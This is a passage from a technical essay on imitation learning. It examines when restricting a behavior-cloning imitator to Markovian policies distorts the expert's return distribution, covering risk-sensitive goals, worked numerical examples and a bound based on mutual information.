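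*Chain-of-Thought Predictive Control* (Jia, Thumuluri et al., 2024) describes this problem for robots that handle objects. According to the paper, a Markovian policy can represent each demonstration, but one fitted to all of them performs worse when the demonstrations conflict, as they may when they come from different demonstrators or from separate runs of the same planning algorithm. The paper recommends a policy that uses history to distinguish between the demonstrations. In the ten-stage task, the imitator only needs to remember its last action. It chooses its first action by coin toss and repeats it at every later stage.

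Reproducing a mixture of demonstrators may not be desirable, even when it is possible. If half of the recordings come from a careful driver and half from a reckless one, a faithful copy of the pool drives recklessly on half of its trips. Someone who wants only careful driving needs labels that identify who made each recording, and giving the imitator memory does not replace them. Matching the pool's average return is also limited reassurance, because that average can differ from every demonstrator's. In the ten-stage example, the imitator matches the pool's average of 5, but the two demonstrators average 10 and 0.

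Lazzati and colleagues give a related example in which the agent moves along a line of n positions and succeeds by reaching either end. The demonstrator starts at a random position, picks left or right by a coin toss, and keeps going that way, so it always succeeds within n steps. A stationary clone chooses each move from its current position alone. Near the right end, most demonstrations passing through are moving right, so the clone usually goes right too. Near the middle, the demonstrations are evenly split, so the clone often changes direction. On a long line, it reaches an end within n steps in only about 86% (1 − e⁻²) of episodes.

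The clone succeeds less often because its policy doesn't use the step number. Lazzati and colleagues point out that a clone that also used the step number could match the demonstrator's state-action distribution perfectly, and it would then succeed just as often. But its trajectories would still differ, since it would sometimes turn around partway along the line. Only the turning around results from the Markovian restriction in the wider sense, which lets the policy depend on the step number as well as the state.

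Block and colleagues mention that when demonstrations pass an obstacle on both sides, a robot may oscillate between the two directions and hit it. If the demonstrators never collide with the obstacle, their exact Markovian counterpart cannot either, because it visits the same states with the same probabilities. A collision therefore points to estimation error or to a policy that does not take the stage as an input.

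### Restriction bias and minimum Markovian error

The restriction bias is the counterpart's distance from the expert, but another Markovian policy may be closer. For the alternating expert, one such policy collects at odd stages and skips at even ones. It is Markovian because its actions depend only on the stage, and it always returns 5, as the expert does. The minimum Markovian error is therefore zero, even though the restriction bias is 1.23.

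Behavior cloning won't find the fixed schedule, however many demonstrations it has. Half of the expert's demonstrations begin with a skip, and the schedule gives these probability zero, so its logarithmic loss is infinite. The coin-tossing counterpart has the lowest loss of any Markovian policy.

Choosing the fixed schedule also requires knowing the reward. Suppose that collecting earns a reward only at odd stages. The alternating expert then collects either all five rewards or none, so its return is 5 or 0 with equal probability. The fixed schedule always returns 5, so its expected return is 2.5 too high, and its Wasserstein distance from the expert is also 2.5. The counterpart still has the right expected return, and its distance is about 1.56. The counterpart matches the expert's expected return whatever the reward is, but a policy chosen to match returns under one reward function can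 be worse than the counterpart under another.

No Markovian policy can match the repeating expert's return distribution, even if its probability of collecting varies by stage. With only one state, the policy is defined by its probabilities of collecting at the ten stages, p_1 to p_10, and its choices at different stages are independent. The variance of its return is therefore Σ p_h(1 − p_h), which is at most 2.5, while the variance of the expert's return is 25.

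The closest Markovian policy differs slightly from the counterpart. For any policy in this task, the Wasserstein distance from the repeating expert is 5 minus the average distance between the policy's return and its median return. The best Markovian policy is therefore the one whose returns are farthest from their median on average. It collects with a probability of about 0.45 at every stage (about 0.55 works equally well), and its distance from the expert is 3.71. This is only 0.06 less than the counterpart's 3.77, and it moves the expected return about half a unit away from the expert's.

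In Lazzati and Metelli's three-stage task, all Markovian policies are equally far from the expert, so the restriction bias and the minimum Markovian error are both 0.5. The case of the alternating expert is different because the randomness comes from the expert's own coin toss, which an imitator can omit. In the three-stage task, the randomness comes from the environment, so every policy faces it and only a policy with memory can compensate for it.

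The restriction bias and the minimum Markovian error differ if the three-stage task repeats. Suppose the third state leads back to the start and the expert compensates for the coin flip in every round, so that its return after K rounds is exactly K. The counterpart adds its own random choice to the environment's in each round. A better Markovian policy follows a fixed schedule, collecting in half of the rounds and skipping in the other half, which adds no randomness but can't remove the environment's. After two rounds, the restriction bias is 0.75 and the minimum Markovian error is 0.5. After 100 rounds, they are about 5.63 and 3.98.

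In these small examples, one can find the best Markovian policy by hand. Lazzati and Metelli suspect that no efficient general method is available, because the search doesn't seem to reduce to a linear program or even to a convex optimization problem. In a convex problem, a point midway between two solutions is at least as good as the worse of them. This fails for the alternating expert. Collecting at odd stages matches its returns exactly, and so does collecting at even stages. The policy midway between these two collects with probability one half at every stage. This policy is the counterpart, and its error is 1.23.

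Because of this difficulty, a simulation that runs behavior cloning on ever larger datasets reveals only the restriction bias. Showing that every Markovian policy would do badly on the same task requires a separate argument, such as the variance bound in the ten-stage example.

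## Theory: which goals make an expert act on history

The experts in the last section followed rules chosen to expose the limits of Markovian policies, but real experts usually have a reason for acting on the past. If the environment is Markovian and the imitator sees the whole state, earlier events don't help predict what will happen next, so the reason has to lie in the expert's goal. Some goals make memory valuable, but others, including some risk-averse ones, never do.

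### A target to reach

Suppose a coin flip gives an expert a reward of 0.6 or 0 and leads to the same state either way. In that state, the expert chooses between a certain reward of 0.4 and an even chance of 1 or 0. Its only goal is a total reward of at least 1.

If the coin paid 0.6, the safe option brings the total to exactly 1, while the gamble reaches the target only half the time, so the expert takes the safe option. If the coin paid nothing, the safe option falls short and the gamble succeeds half the time, so the expert gambles. It therefore reaches the target in 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 75% of episodes.

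A Markovian policy can't distinguish these cases. If it gambles, it succeeds half the time, regardless of the reward from the coin flip. If it plays safe, it succeeds only when that reward was 0.6, which also happens half the time. Every Markovian policy therefore succeeds in 50% of episodes.

| Policy | Expected return | Chance of reaching 1 | Variance | CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.75 | 75% | 0.19 | 0.5 |
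| Markovian counterpart | 0.75 | 50% | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Always safe | 0.7 | 50% | 0.09 | 0.4 |
| Always gamble | 0.8 | 50% | 0.34 | 0.3 |

Always gambling has the highest expected return, so the expert gives up 0.05 on average to reach its target more often. Its Markovian counterpart gambles half the time and has the same expected return as the expert. Every Markovian policy is at a Wasserstein distance of 0.25 from the expert, so the restriction bias and the minimum Markovian error are both 0.25.

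The same behavior is also optimal for other goals. Among all policies with an expected return of 0.75, it has the lowest variance, and no policy has a higher CVaR at level 0.5. An observer could not tell from the recordings which of these goals the expert had.

### Expected utility and the accumulated reward

The target is an expected-utility goal. A utility function U assigns a value to each return, and the expert maximizes the average of U(return). For the target, U is 1 for returns of at least 1 and 0 otherwise.

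For such goals, an expert needs to remember only one number. Bäuerle and Rieder (2014), in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, prove that some optimal policy depends only on the stage, the state and the reward accumulated so far. One can find it by working backward from the end of the episode. Let V_h(s,g) be the highest expected utility that the expert can still achieve from state s at stage h with accumulated reward g. After the last stage, this is U(g). Before that,

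V_h(s,g) = max_a Σ_{s′} p_h(s′|s,a) V_{h+1}(s′, g + r_h(s,a)).

If two histories reach the same state at the same stage with the same accumulated reward, the expert faces the same possible total rewards after each, so it can treat them alike. It also doesn't need to randomize, since at least one action is optimal.

Bäuerle and Rieder state the theorem for costs and note that rewards work the same way. They assume bounded positive amounts and a continuous, strictly increasing utility function, plus technical conditions that hold whenever there are finitely many states and actions. The target's utility function is neither continuous nor strictly increasing, because it jumps at 1 and is flat elsewhere. But in a finite task, the backward calculation works for any utility function.

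Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, give a more general treatment. They add a quantity called stock to the state, which is the accumulated reward plus a starting value that the designer chooses. With a starting value of −1 in the target example, the stock after the coin flip is −0.4 or −1, which shows how much the expert still needs. If the task discounts rewards by γ, the stock changes at each step according to

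new stock = (old stock + reward) / γ,

which keeps it on the same scale as the rewards still to come.

Their method keeps track of entire return distributions while working backward. The goals it can handle depend on the type of task:

- With a finite horizon and no discounting, it can optimize any expected utility.
- With a finite horizon and discounting, it requires that multiplying all returns by γ never reverse a preference. The chance of exceeding a threshold meets this condition if the starting stock encodes the threshold, and so does the expected squared distance from a target.
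- With an infinite horizon and discounting, the guarantee also requires that small changes in the return distribution have only small effects on the score. Expected return, CVaR and the expected absolute distance from a target qualify. The chance of exceeding a threshold doesn't, because a tiny change in returns can move many episodes across it.

Ávila Pires and colleagues also used stock in a neural network that plays the video game Pong. They could give a single trained network different target scores by changing its starting stock.

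### CVaR and a moving threshold

CVaR is not itself an expected utility, but choosing a threshold b turns it into one. For a return G,

CVaR at level c = max_b { b − E[max(b − G, 0)] / c }.

Once b is fixed, the expert only has to minimize its average shortfall below b. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) uses the equivalent formula for costs to prove that an optimal policy needs only the state, the stage and a running threshold. Without discounting, this threshold is its initial value minus the cost accumulated so far. The result requires bounded, non-negative costs and technical conditions similar to those for expected utility.

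In the target example, the best threshold for CVaR at level 0.5 is b = 1. If the coin flip paid 0.6, the expert needs 0.4 more to reach b, so playing safe leaves no shortfall, while gambling leaves an average shortfall of 0.2. If the flip paid nothing, playing safe leaves a shortfall of 0.6 and gambling leaves 0.5 on average. The expert therefore plays safe after the 0.6 payoff and gambles after the zero payoff, as it does when its goal is to reach the target. Its average shortfall is 0.25, so its CVaR is 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The best Markovian policy always plays safe and has a CVaR of 0.4.

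At level 0.25, however, the target-seeking expert has a CVaR of 0 because it ends a quarter of its episodes with nothing, while always playing safe gives 0.4, the highest possible value. An expert who cares about the worst quarter of episodes therefore doesn't need memory in this task. Theorems of this kind identify what is enough for an optimal policy in every task, but a particular task may need less.

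The expert also has to stick to its original plan. Suppose the coin paid nothing and the expert now reapplies CVaR at level 0.5 to the remaining outcomes alone. The gamble has a CVaR of 0 and the safe option one of 0.4, so the expert would abandon the plan and play safe. It would prefer the gamble at this point only if it used a level above about 0.83. This change of preference is called time inconsistency. Bäuerle and Ott point out that it disappears if the expert commits to a threshold instead of a level, and lowers the threshold as rewards come in. So two people with the same stated attitude to risk may differ in whether they act on history, depending on whether they keep to the plan or reconsider at each stage.

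Another approach adds the current risk level, rather than a running threshold, to the state. *Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs* (Feinberg and Ding, 2022) reports that an older method of this type computes only a lower bound on the optimal CVaR of the total cost.

### Trading average return against variance

An investor may want the highest expected return that keeps the variance below some limit. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives an example in which this goal requires memory. The agent can stop immediately with nothing, or enter a lottery that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability and then choose whether to collect another 1, as in Lazzati and Metelli's three-stage task. It wants the highest expected return with zero variance. An agent that knows its accumulated reward can enter the lottery and collect the extra 1 only if the lottery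 paid 0, so it always finishes with exactly 1. A Markovian agent can't base its choice on what the lottery paid, so it can avoid variance only by stopping with nothing.

Turning down a free reward in the three-stage task is therefore optimal for an expert who requires zero variance. Mannor and Tsitsiklis acknowledge that mean-variance goals can lead a decision maker to behave oddly, deliberately seeking losses after unexpectedly large early rewards to keep the variance down.

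The accumulated reward is again all the history a policy needs, provided that the policy can randomize. The proof applies the occupancy theorem to a state that includes the accumulated reward. For any history-dependent policy, some policy that uses only the stage, the state and the accumulated reward reaches each combination of state and accumulated reward just as often. At the end of the episode the accumulated reward is the return, so both policies have the same return distribution. The result therefore covers every goal that depends only on the return distribution.

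Without randomization, an expert may use irrelevant history in place of a coin toss. In another of Mannor and Tsitsiklis's examples, an agent passes through one of two states by chance and later chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a risky reward with mean 1 and variance 1. The variance of its return must not exceed 1/2. Always taking the risk would break this limit, while never taking it would earn nothing. If one of the earlier states has a probability of at most about 0.29, the agent can stay within the limit and still earn something on average by taking the risk only after passing through that state. The earlier state has no effect on the reward, so an imitator could ignore it and take the risk at random with the same overall probability, without changing the return distribution.

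Optimal mean-variance policies are hard to compute. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that the problem is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case quickly. Their proof uses an episode that either ends at once with zero reward or goes through a list of whole numbers, each of which the agent must add to or subtract from its total. The variance is zero only if that total is also zero, so the agent must split the list into two groups with equal sums, which is a well-known hard problem. When rewards are small whole numbers, Mannor and Tsitsiklis can approximate the best trade-off between mean and variance in reasonable time by tracking the accumulated reward. Nevertheless, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) says the problem still lacks an efficient approach. A real expert with this goal may well rely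 on a rule of thumb, which might not use history in the same way as the optimal policy.

### Goals for which the past cancels out

An expert who maximizes expected return can ignore its accumulated reward, because the same amount is added to the total whatever it does next. The same is true of an expert with exponential utility, which Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced to Markov decision processes in 1972. For a risk-averse expert, the utility of a return G is −e^(−kG), and a larger k means stronger risk aversion. If the expert has accumulated g and will earn a random further amount X, its expected utility is

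E[−e^(−k(g+X))] = e^(−kg) × E[−e^(−kX)].

The factor e^(−kg) is positive and the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. Bäuerle and Rieder prove by induction that the factor can be pulled out at every stage, leaving a calculation that uses only the state and the stage.

In the target example, an expert with exponential utility compares e^(−0.4k) for the safe option with (1 + e^(−k))/2 for the gamble, and prefers the smaller. Whatever the coin paid, it plays safe if k is above about 0.82 and gambles if k is below that. The expert can still be sensitive to variance. When k is small, it ranks policies approximately by expected return minus k/2 times the variance, which is nearly the same trade-off a mean-variance expert makes, but it needs only a Markovian policy.

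Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Marthe and colleagues that, without stock, dynamic programming on return distributions can optimize only exponential utilities in undiscounted, finite-horizon tasks (expected return is the limiting case as k approaches zero). This result applies to methods that must work for every task. In an individual task, other utilities may not require extra memory, particularly if the state already contains the relevant total. Bäuerle and Rieder give the example of a gambler who repeatedly bets part of their capital and whose utility is a power of the final capital. The best fraction to bet is the same in every round. If the gambler wins 60% of rounds and has square-root utility, that fraction is about 38%. The amount bet still depends on the gambler's capital, so the bets would appear to depend on history to an imitator that could not see the capital.

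Nested risk measures are also compatible with Markovian policies. Instead of judging the total return, the expert applies a risk measure to the value of the next stage and works backward:

V_h(s) = max_a { r_h(s,a) + CVaR_c[V_{h+1}(s′)] }.

Bäuerle and Rieder credit Andrzej Ruszczyński (2010) with a general theory of nested goals. Adding a fixed amount to every outcome raises CVaR by that amount, so the accumulated reward again doesn't affect the choice. In the target example with c = 0.5, the gamble is worth 0 and the safe option 0.4, so the expert always chooses the safe option. The time-inconsistent expert makes the same choice when it reconsiders after the coin flip. The nested goal makes planning simpler and consistent over time, but it differs from CVaR of the total return, on which this expert scores 0.4 instead of the possible 0.5.

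### Goals that score a single episode

Some goals depend on which states an agent visits in an episode, not only on the return. For example, an explorer might want to visit all parts of a building equally often. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) measures this by entropy, which is highest when visits are spread evenly. It distinguishes the entropy of the average visits over many episodes from the average entropy within one episode. By the occupancy theorem, a Markovian policy can always maximize the first, but maximizing the second may require memory.

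Mutti and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough time to explore both. A policy without memory picks a room at random each time the agent is in the middle. It explores evenly over many episodes, but in some episodes it visits the same room twice. An agent with memory always goes to the other room. However, if touring a room always takes the same number of steps, a policy that depends on the stage can go left first and right second, so the example shows a limitation only of stationary policies. If chance determined the first room, knowing the stage would no longer help, and the agent would need to remember where it had been. Mutti and colleagues also prove that some deterministic history-dependent policy is always optimal for the single-episode goal, and that Markovian policies are suboptimal whenever the best of them has to randomize.

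Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, extend the distinction to other goals that are nonlinear functions of visit frequencies. Expected return is linear in these frequencies, so averaging the visits and then scoring them gives the same result as scoring each episode and then averaging the scores. For a nonlinear goal, the two results can differ. The paper shows that when the score uses the combined visits from n episodes, the loss from optimizing the long-run average instead shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The loss can therefore be largest when an agent has only one episode.

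In one simulation, the imitator has to spend one third of a 12-step episode in one state and two thirds in the other, as the expert does. The history-dependent policy matches these proportions exactly in every episode, while the policy optimized for the long-run average often misses them. That second policy is stationary because it is computed without using the stage. If moves between the states were deterministic, a fixed schedule could match the proportions just as well, so the comparison may overstate the value of memory.

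In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) prove that, for endless, discounted episodes, there is a task in which some stage-dependent policy does better than every stationary policy, and some history-dependent policy does better than every Markovian one. They also prove that an optimal policy needs only a running record of discounted visits to each state-action pair. This record is usually as large as the full history, because almost every history produces a different one. Without discounting, the order of visits no longer matters, and the record can be much smaller than the history. For example, ten visits among three states can occur in 59,049 orders but give only 66 different sets of counts.

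Santos and colleagues tested a planning algorithm that uses this record. They measured imitation by the squared distance between the visits in one episode and the expert's average visits. In a simulation of driving a car up a hill, the algorithm's distance was 0.04, compared with 0.07 for the best stationary policy under the long-run goal. On a grid-world task it was 0.02 compared with 0.05, and on a taxi task both distances were 0.05.

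This goal differs from matching the expert's return distribution and can conflict with it. The repeating expert in the ten-stage task collects every reward in half of all episodes and none in the rest. An imitator that matches the expert's average collection rate of one half within every episode always collects exactly five rewards. Its returns are at a Wasserstein distance of 5 from the expert's, compared with 3.77 for the Markovian counterpart. Memory makes the imitation worse here because the imitator uses it to remove the expert's variation between episodes.

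### Imitating risk-sensitive experts

Most of these results concern an agent that knows its goal and looks for the best policy. In *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?*, Muni, Derman and colleagues (2025) examine how risk-sensitive goals affect the imitation of such an agent. They question two standard assumptions of imitation learning, that experts maximize expected return and that their policies are Markovian. They show that standard methods can't capture all the policies that are optimal under risk-sensitive criteria, and characterize the optimal policies.

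Lazzati and Metelli construct a single expert, while Muni and colleagues start from the expert's attitude to risk. They also argue from behavioral economics that people are sensitive to risk and act on past experience. This is a claim about how people actually behave, so optimality theorems cannot settle it.

Some risk-sensitive experts are Markovian. Exponential utility and nested risk measures never require memory of past rewards, and an expert who maximizes CVaR may not need it in a given task. Evidence that an expert dislikes risk is therefore not enough to show that a Markovian imitator will get the expert's return distribution wrong. It also matters whether the expert's best action at a given state and stage changes with its accumulated reward.

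## Theory: when the Markovian restriction is harmless

Restricting an imitator to Markovian policies is harmless if the expert's choices depend only on the current state and stage, because the expert's Markovian counterpart then behaves exactly as the expert does. The restriction is also harmless if the two behave differently but have the same return distribution. In both cases the restriction bias is zero, so behavior cloning with enough data reproduces the expert's return distribution.

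### Experts who are already Markovian

Suppose the expert is Markovian, taking action a in state s at stage h with probability π_h(a|s) whatever happened earlier. Then d_h(s,a) = d_h(s) × π_h(a|s), so the ratio that defines the counterpart, d_h(s,a)/d_h(s), is just π_h(a|s). The counterpart therefore produces every trajectory as often as the expert does, and the two return distributions agree for every reward function. Laroche and colleagues prove the corresponding result for stationary policies, showing that the construction returns a Markovian policy unchanged, except perhaps in states that the policy never visits. Lazzati and Metelli describe behavior cloning as unbiased when the expert is Markovian, and its error kept shrinking with more data when they simulated such experts.

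Some experiments meet this condition by design. Foster and colleagues tested behavior cloning on a simulated walking figure and on the Atari game Beamrider. In both, the expert was a neural network that saw only the current state, and the imitator had the same architecture. Such experiments are useful for studying estimation error, but they can't reveal restriction bias.

Knowing the expert's goal is not enough to establish the condition. If the expert maximizes expected return, some optimal policy is Markovian, but the expert may follow a non-Markovian one when two actions are equally good. In the earlier example, the safe road and the shortcut both pay 0.5 on average, so a courier who cares only about average earnings has no reason to prefer either. If that courier took the shortcut only after poor earnings, out of habit, the Wasserstein distance between the courier's return distribution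 and the counterpart's would be 0.24.

The condition also has to hold for the dataset as a whole, and recordings pooled from several Markovian policies usually violate it. This includes recordings of an agent that keeps learning between episodes. Laroche and colleagues treat these recordings as coming from a single expert that picks one of the agent's successive policies at random for each episode. Recordings of a person whose habits change over months usually violate the condition for the same reason.

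### Why the stage matters

Laroche and colleagues' process with one state and two actions shows how large the error can be when a policy doesn't depend on the stage. The expert continues n times and then stops. If each continuation earns a reward of 1 and there is no discounting, the expert's return is always n.

The stationary counterpart continues with probability n/(n+1) at every step, so it earns a return of k with probability

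(n/(n+1))^k × 1/(n+1).

The counterpart's return has a geometric distribution with mean n and variance n(n+1). Since the expert's return is always n, the Wasserstein distance is the average absolute difference between the counterpart's return and n, which is 2n × (n/(n+1))^n.

For n = 10, the stationary counterpart matches the expert's average return, but the variance of its return is 110 instead of 0, and the Wasserstein distance between the two return distributions is about 7.7. It earns exactly 10 in only 3.5% of episodes, and in 9% it stops immediately and earns nothing. For large n, the Wasserstein distance is about 74% of the expert's return.

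In this process, a policy whose input includes the stage can match any expert exactly. An agent still running at stage h has continued h − 1 times, so the stage alone determines the history. For example, if the expert stops after 5 continuations in half of its episodes and after 15 in the rest, this policy stops at stage 6 with probability one half and otherwise at stage 16.

### States that contain the history

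A recorded state can also contain the information that the expert remembers. Suppose the courier's phone shows the day's earnings, and the recordings include this display. A courier who considers only the junction, the leg and the earnings is then Markovian.

Because the state includes the accumulated reward, a Markovian imitator matches the courier's distribution of earnings even if the courier also uses other memories, such as the route taken on legs one and two, as in Mannor and Tsitsiklis's proof. This argument covers only the reward that the display tracks, so the distribution of distance driven may still differ if the courier's choices also depend on the early route.

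In text generation, the state can contain the entire history. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens (words or parts of words) written so far. An action is the next token, and the transition appends it to the text. Every history-dependent policy is then Markovian, so the restriction excludes none of them.

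Language models usually learn by predicting the next token, which is behavior cloning in this process. Foster and colleagues point out that minimizing the logarithmic loss is maximum likelihood estimation of the expert's distribution over whole trajectories. So if the candidate policies include the expert's, the imitator's distribution of complete texts converges to the expert's, and so does the distribution of any score computed from the text.

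A model can match the distribution of texts without matching a score that depends on something outside the text. Suppose a weather reporter looks out of the window and writes "rain" on rainy days. A model trained only on the reports will write "rain" just as often, but regardless of the weather, so its reports will be less accurate.

Having the full history in the state removes the Markovian restriction, but a model may still be unable to represent the expert for other reasons. Rohatgi and colleagues mention models that are too small to capture the variety of text on the internet, and small models trained to imitate larger ones. They show that next-token training can make the resulting errors worse. In some cases, training selects a model whose error grows with the length of the text, even though another candidate is close to the expert. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance,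 which compares the probabilities of complete texts.

Foster and colleagues also ran a small language experiment in which the restriction was harmless because the state contained the whole string. The expert was a small version of the language model GPT-2, trained to complete strings of three kinds of brackets so that all of them close in the correct order. The imitator had the same architecture and learned from the expert's output. A valid string scored 1 and any other string scored 0. For a fixed number of demonstrations, the imitator fell further behind the expert as the strings got longer. This gap is estimation error. Foster and colleagues attribute it to the fact that longer strings require a more complex policy, which is harder to learn.

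If the state held only the latest bracket, even the average score could be wrong. Suppose the expert writes `([])` or `[[]]` with equal probability. The third bracket is the same in both strings, so a policy that depends only on this bracket and the stage can't reliably match the fourth bracket to the first. Its strings are valid half the time, while the expert's always are. The occupancy theorem doesn't guarantee the correct average here because validity depends on the whole string, not just the latest bracket.

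### Fully deterministic tasks

If the environment, the starting state and the expert are all deterministic, every expert episode follows the same trajectory. Each stage then has only one state and one expert action, so the Markovian counterpart takes that action with probability one and follows the same path. This holds however complicated the expert's rule is. For example, if an inspector tours a building and avoids rooms already visited, an imitator can reproduce the tour from a fixed list of moves, without remembering which rooms it has visited.

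Randomness in the expert, the environment or the starting state alone can break this result. In the ten-stage task, the environment and start are deterministic, but the alternating expert tosses a coin for its first action, and the restriction bias is 1.23. In Lazzati and Metelli's three-stage task, only the environment is random, and the bias is 0.5. The bias would be the same if that task instead started at random in one of the two states that the environment's coin flip leads to.

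But randomness is harmless if different histories never lead to the same state at the same stage. Suppose couriers start from one of two depots at random, and routes from different depots never cross. The current junction then identifies the starting depot and, if everything else is deterministic, the rest of the history.

### Averages and single payments

The counterpart always matches the expert's average return, which is enough for someone who cares only about the total over many independent episodes. Over 10,000 episodes of the three-stage task, for example, the expert's total is exactly 10,000. The counterpart's total has the same mean, with a standard deviation of about 71, or 0.7% of the mean.

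If only one stage pays, the counterpart matches the whole return distribution. Call that stage k. The return is then r_k(s,a), so

P(return = x) = Σ d_k(s,a), summed over all s and a with r_k(s,a) = x.

The expert and the counterpart have the same occupancy measure at stage k, so they have the same return distribution. For example, if leg six is the only leg that pays, the courier and the counterpart have the same distribution of earnings, because they reach the jam, the station and the market equally often. Fixed payments on other legs would add the same amount to every return, so the two distributions would still match.

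A nonzero reward can also come at different stages in different episodes, as long as each episode has at most one. Receiving x at stage 3 and receiving x at stage 4 are then mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up, and each comes from the occupancy measure. *Hista and Numca* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning for language models, uses such a reward, scoring the model only when its text ends, which may happen after any number of tokens. Similarly, if a crash ends the episode, the probability of a crash is the sum of its probabilities at each stage, so the counterpart crashes exactly as often as the expert.

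The task itself must limit each episode to at most one payment. In the three-stage task, the expert always receives exactly one payment, but the task allows up to two, and the expert's Markovian counterpart sometimes receives none or two.

### Two possible returns

Suppose the task allows only two returns, u and v, with u < v. The expected return J then determines the probability of the higher one:

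P(return = v) = (J − u)/(v − u).

When an episode's return can only be 0 or 1, policies with equal average returns also have equal return distributions. One of Foster and colleagues' experiments is a driving game in which a car moves forward one step at a time and can change lanes to avoid obstacles. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. If an expert reaches the goal in 90% of episodes, its Markovian counterpart does too, and both have a return variance of 0.09.

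In such tasks, the Wasserstein distance between any two policies' return distributions is the difference between their average returns. Guarantees about an imitator's average return, such as the bound from Rajaraman and colleagues, therefore apply to its whole return distribution. This also means that a benchmark that records only success or failure at the end of an episode cannot detect restriction bias. A stationary imitator may still have a lower success rate than the expert, because its actions cannot depend on the stage.

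The recorded state, action and stage must be enough to determine success. The target-seeking expert in the previous section also either succeeds or fails, but which one depends on the accumulated reward, which the state doesn't include. No Markovian policy succeeds as often as that expert. So relabeling a return as success or failure doesn't make the restriction harmless.

### Measuring dependence on history

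Even if a task meets none of these conditions exactly, the expert may rely on history only slightly. A measure of this reliance gives an upper bound on the restriction bias.

Under either policy, the probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for both, so they cancel in the ratio:

P_expert(trajectory) / P_counterpart(trajectory) = Π_h [π_h(a_h | history, s_h) / m_h(a_h | s_h)].

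The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the expert's trajectories. It is finite because the counterpart gives positive probability to every action that the expert sometimes takes in a given state and stage. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

KL = Σ_h E[ln π_h(a_h | history, s_h) − ln m_h(a_h | s_h)] = Σ_h I(a_h ; history | s_h).

Here I is the mutual information between the action and the history, given the state. It measures how much the earlier states and actions help predict the expert's action at that stage when the current state is already known. The second equality holds because m_h(a|s) is the expert's probability of taking action a, averaged over the histories that lead to s at stage h.

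Pinsker's inequality says that the total variation distance between two distributions is at most √(KL/2). The return is a function of the trajectory, so the return distributions are at least as close in total variation as the trajectory distributions. Finally, all returns lie between 0 and H, so turning one return distribution into the other moves probability by at most H. Together, these steps give

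restriction bias ≤ H × √(½ Σ_h I(a_h ; history | s_h)).

In the three-stage task, only the action at stage 3 depends on history. The history determines that action, while the state alone leaves two equally likely possibilities. The mutual information is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69. This gives a bound of 3 × √(0.69/2), or about 1.77, compared with a true restriction bias of 0.5.

The bound is loose here for three reasons. Pinsker's inequality gives a total variation distance of at most 0.59, but the actual distance is 0.5, which would reduce the bound to 1.5. The bound also assumes that returns can be as high as 3, while the highest possible return in this task is 2, which would reduce it further to 1. Finally, it assumes that the displaced probability moves across the whole range, but it moves only one unit, from a return of 1 to 0 or 2, which gives the true value of 0.5.

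The table applies the bound to the three-stage expert, two variants of it, and the two experts in the ten-stage task.

| Expert | Sum of mutual information | Bound | Restriction bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage expert | 0.69 | 1.77 | 0.5 |
| Same, but skips with probability 0.6 after a reward and 0.4 otherwise | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.1 |
| Same as the first, but stage 2 never pays | 0.69 | 1.77 | 0 |
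| Alternating expert | 6.24 | 17.7 | 1.23 |
| Repeating expert | 6.24 | 17.7 | 3.77 |

The second row shows that the restriction bias is small when the expert relies only weakly on history. The bound is most useful in such cases, because it is at least H, the largest possible distance, once the sum reaches 2. In a long episode, even a slight reliance on history at every stage can make the sum that large.

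The restriction can be harmless even when the sum is positive. In the third row, the expert's last action still depends on what happened earlier, but only stage 3 gives a reward, so the return distributions are identical. The alternating and repeating experts have the same sum but very different biases, because mutual information doesn't depend on rewards.

If the sum is zero, the expert and the counterpart have the same trajectory distribution, and the restriction is harmless for every reward function. If it is positive, some reward function gives them different return distributions. In another proof, Lazzati and Metelli use such a reward function, which assigns a different power of ten to each combination of state, action and stage. The digits of the return then identify the whole trajectory, so two policies with different trajectory distributions also have different return distributions.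 But the resulting bias may be tiny, because most of these rewards are close to zero.

One can estimate the sum from recordings by training two models to predict the expert's actions, one with the history and one without. The sum is the difference between their lowest achievable log losses per episode. If the model with the history learns poorly, the estimate will be too low. Like the occupancy theorem, the bound requires the recorded state to contain everything that affects the transitions.

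## Theory: how much history an imitator needs, and how much data

An imitator that conditions on the full history can represent any expert, so it has no restriction bias. It could learn as in behavior cloning, by counting the expert's actions separately for each possible history. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of stages, and each demonstration follows only one of them.

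### The cost of remembering everything

Lazzati and Metelli prove that on some tasks, every learning method needs a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the number of stages if it has to match the expert's return distribution in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). In their task, with S states and H stages, (S − 1)^(H−1) − 1 demonstrations still leave an average total variation of at least 1/(2e), or about 0.18, even if the learner knows all the rewards and transition probabilities.

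With S = 11 and H = 5, there are 9,999 demonstrations. Every episode starts in the same state. At each of the next four stages, the environment picks one of ten states with equal probability, whatever the agent does, so there are 10,000 equally likely state sequences. The expert takes the same action at the first four stages and chooses its last action by looking up the whole sequence in an arbitrary table. Its choice after one sequence therefore gives no information about its choice after another.

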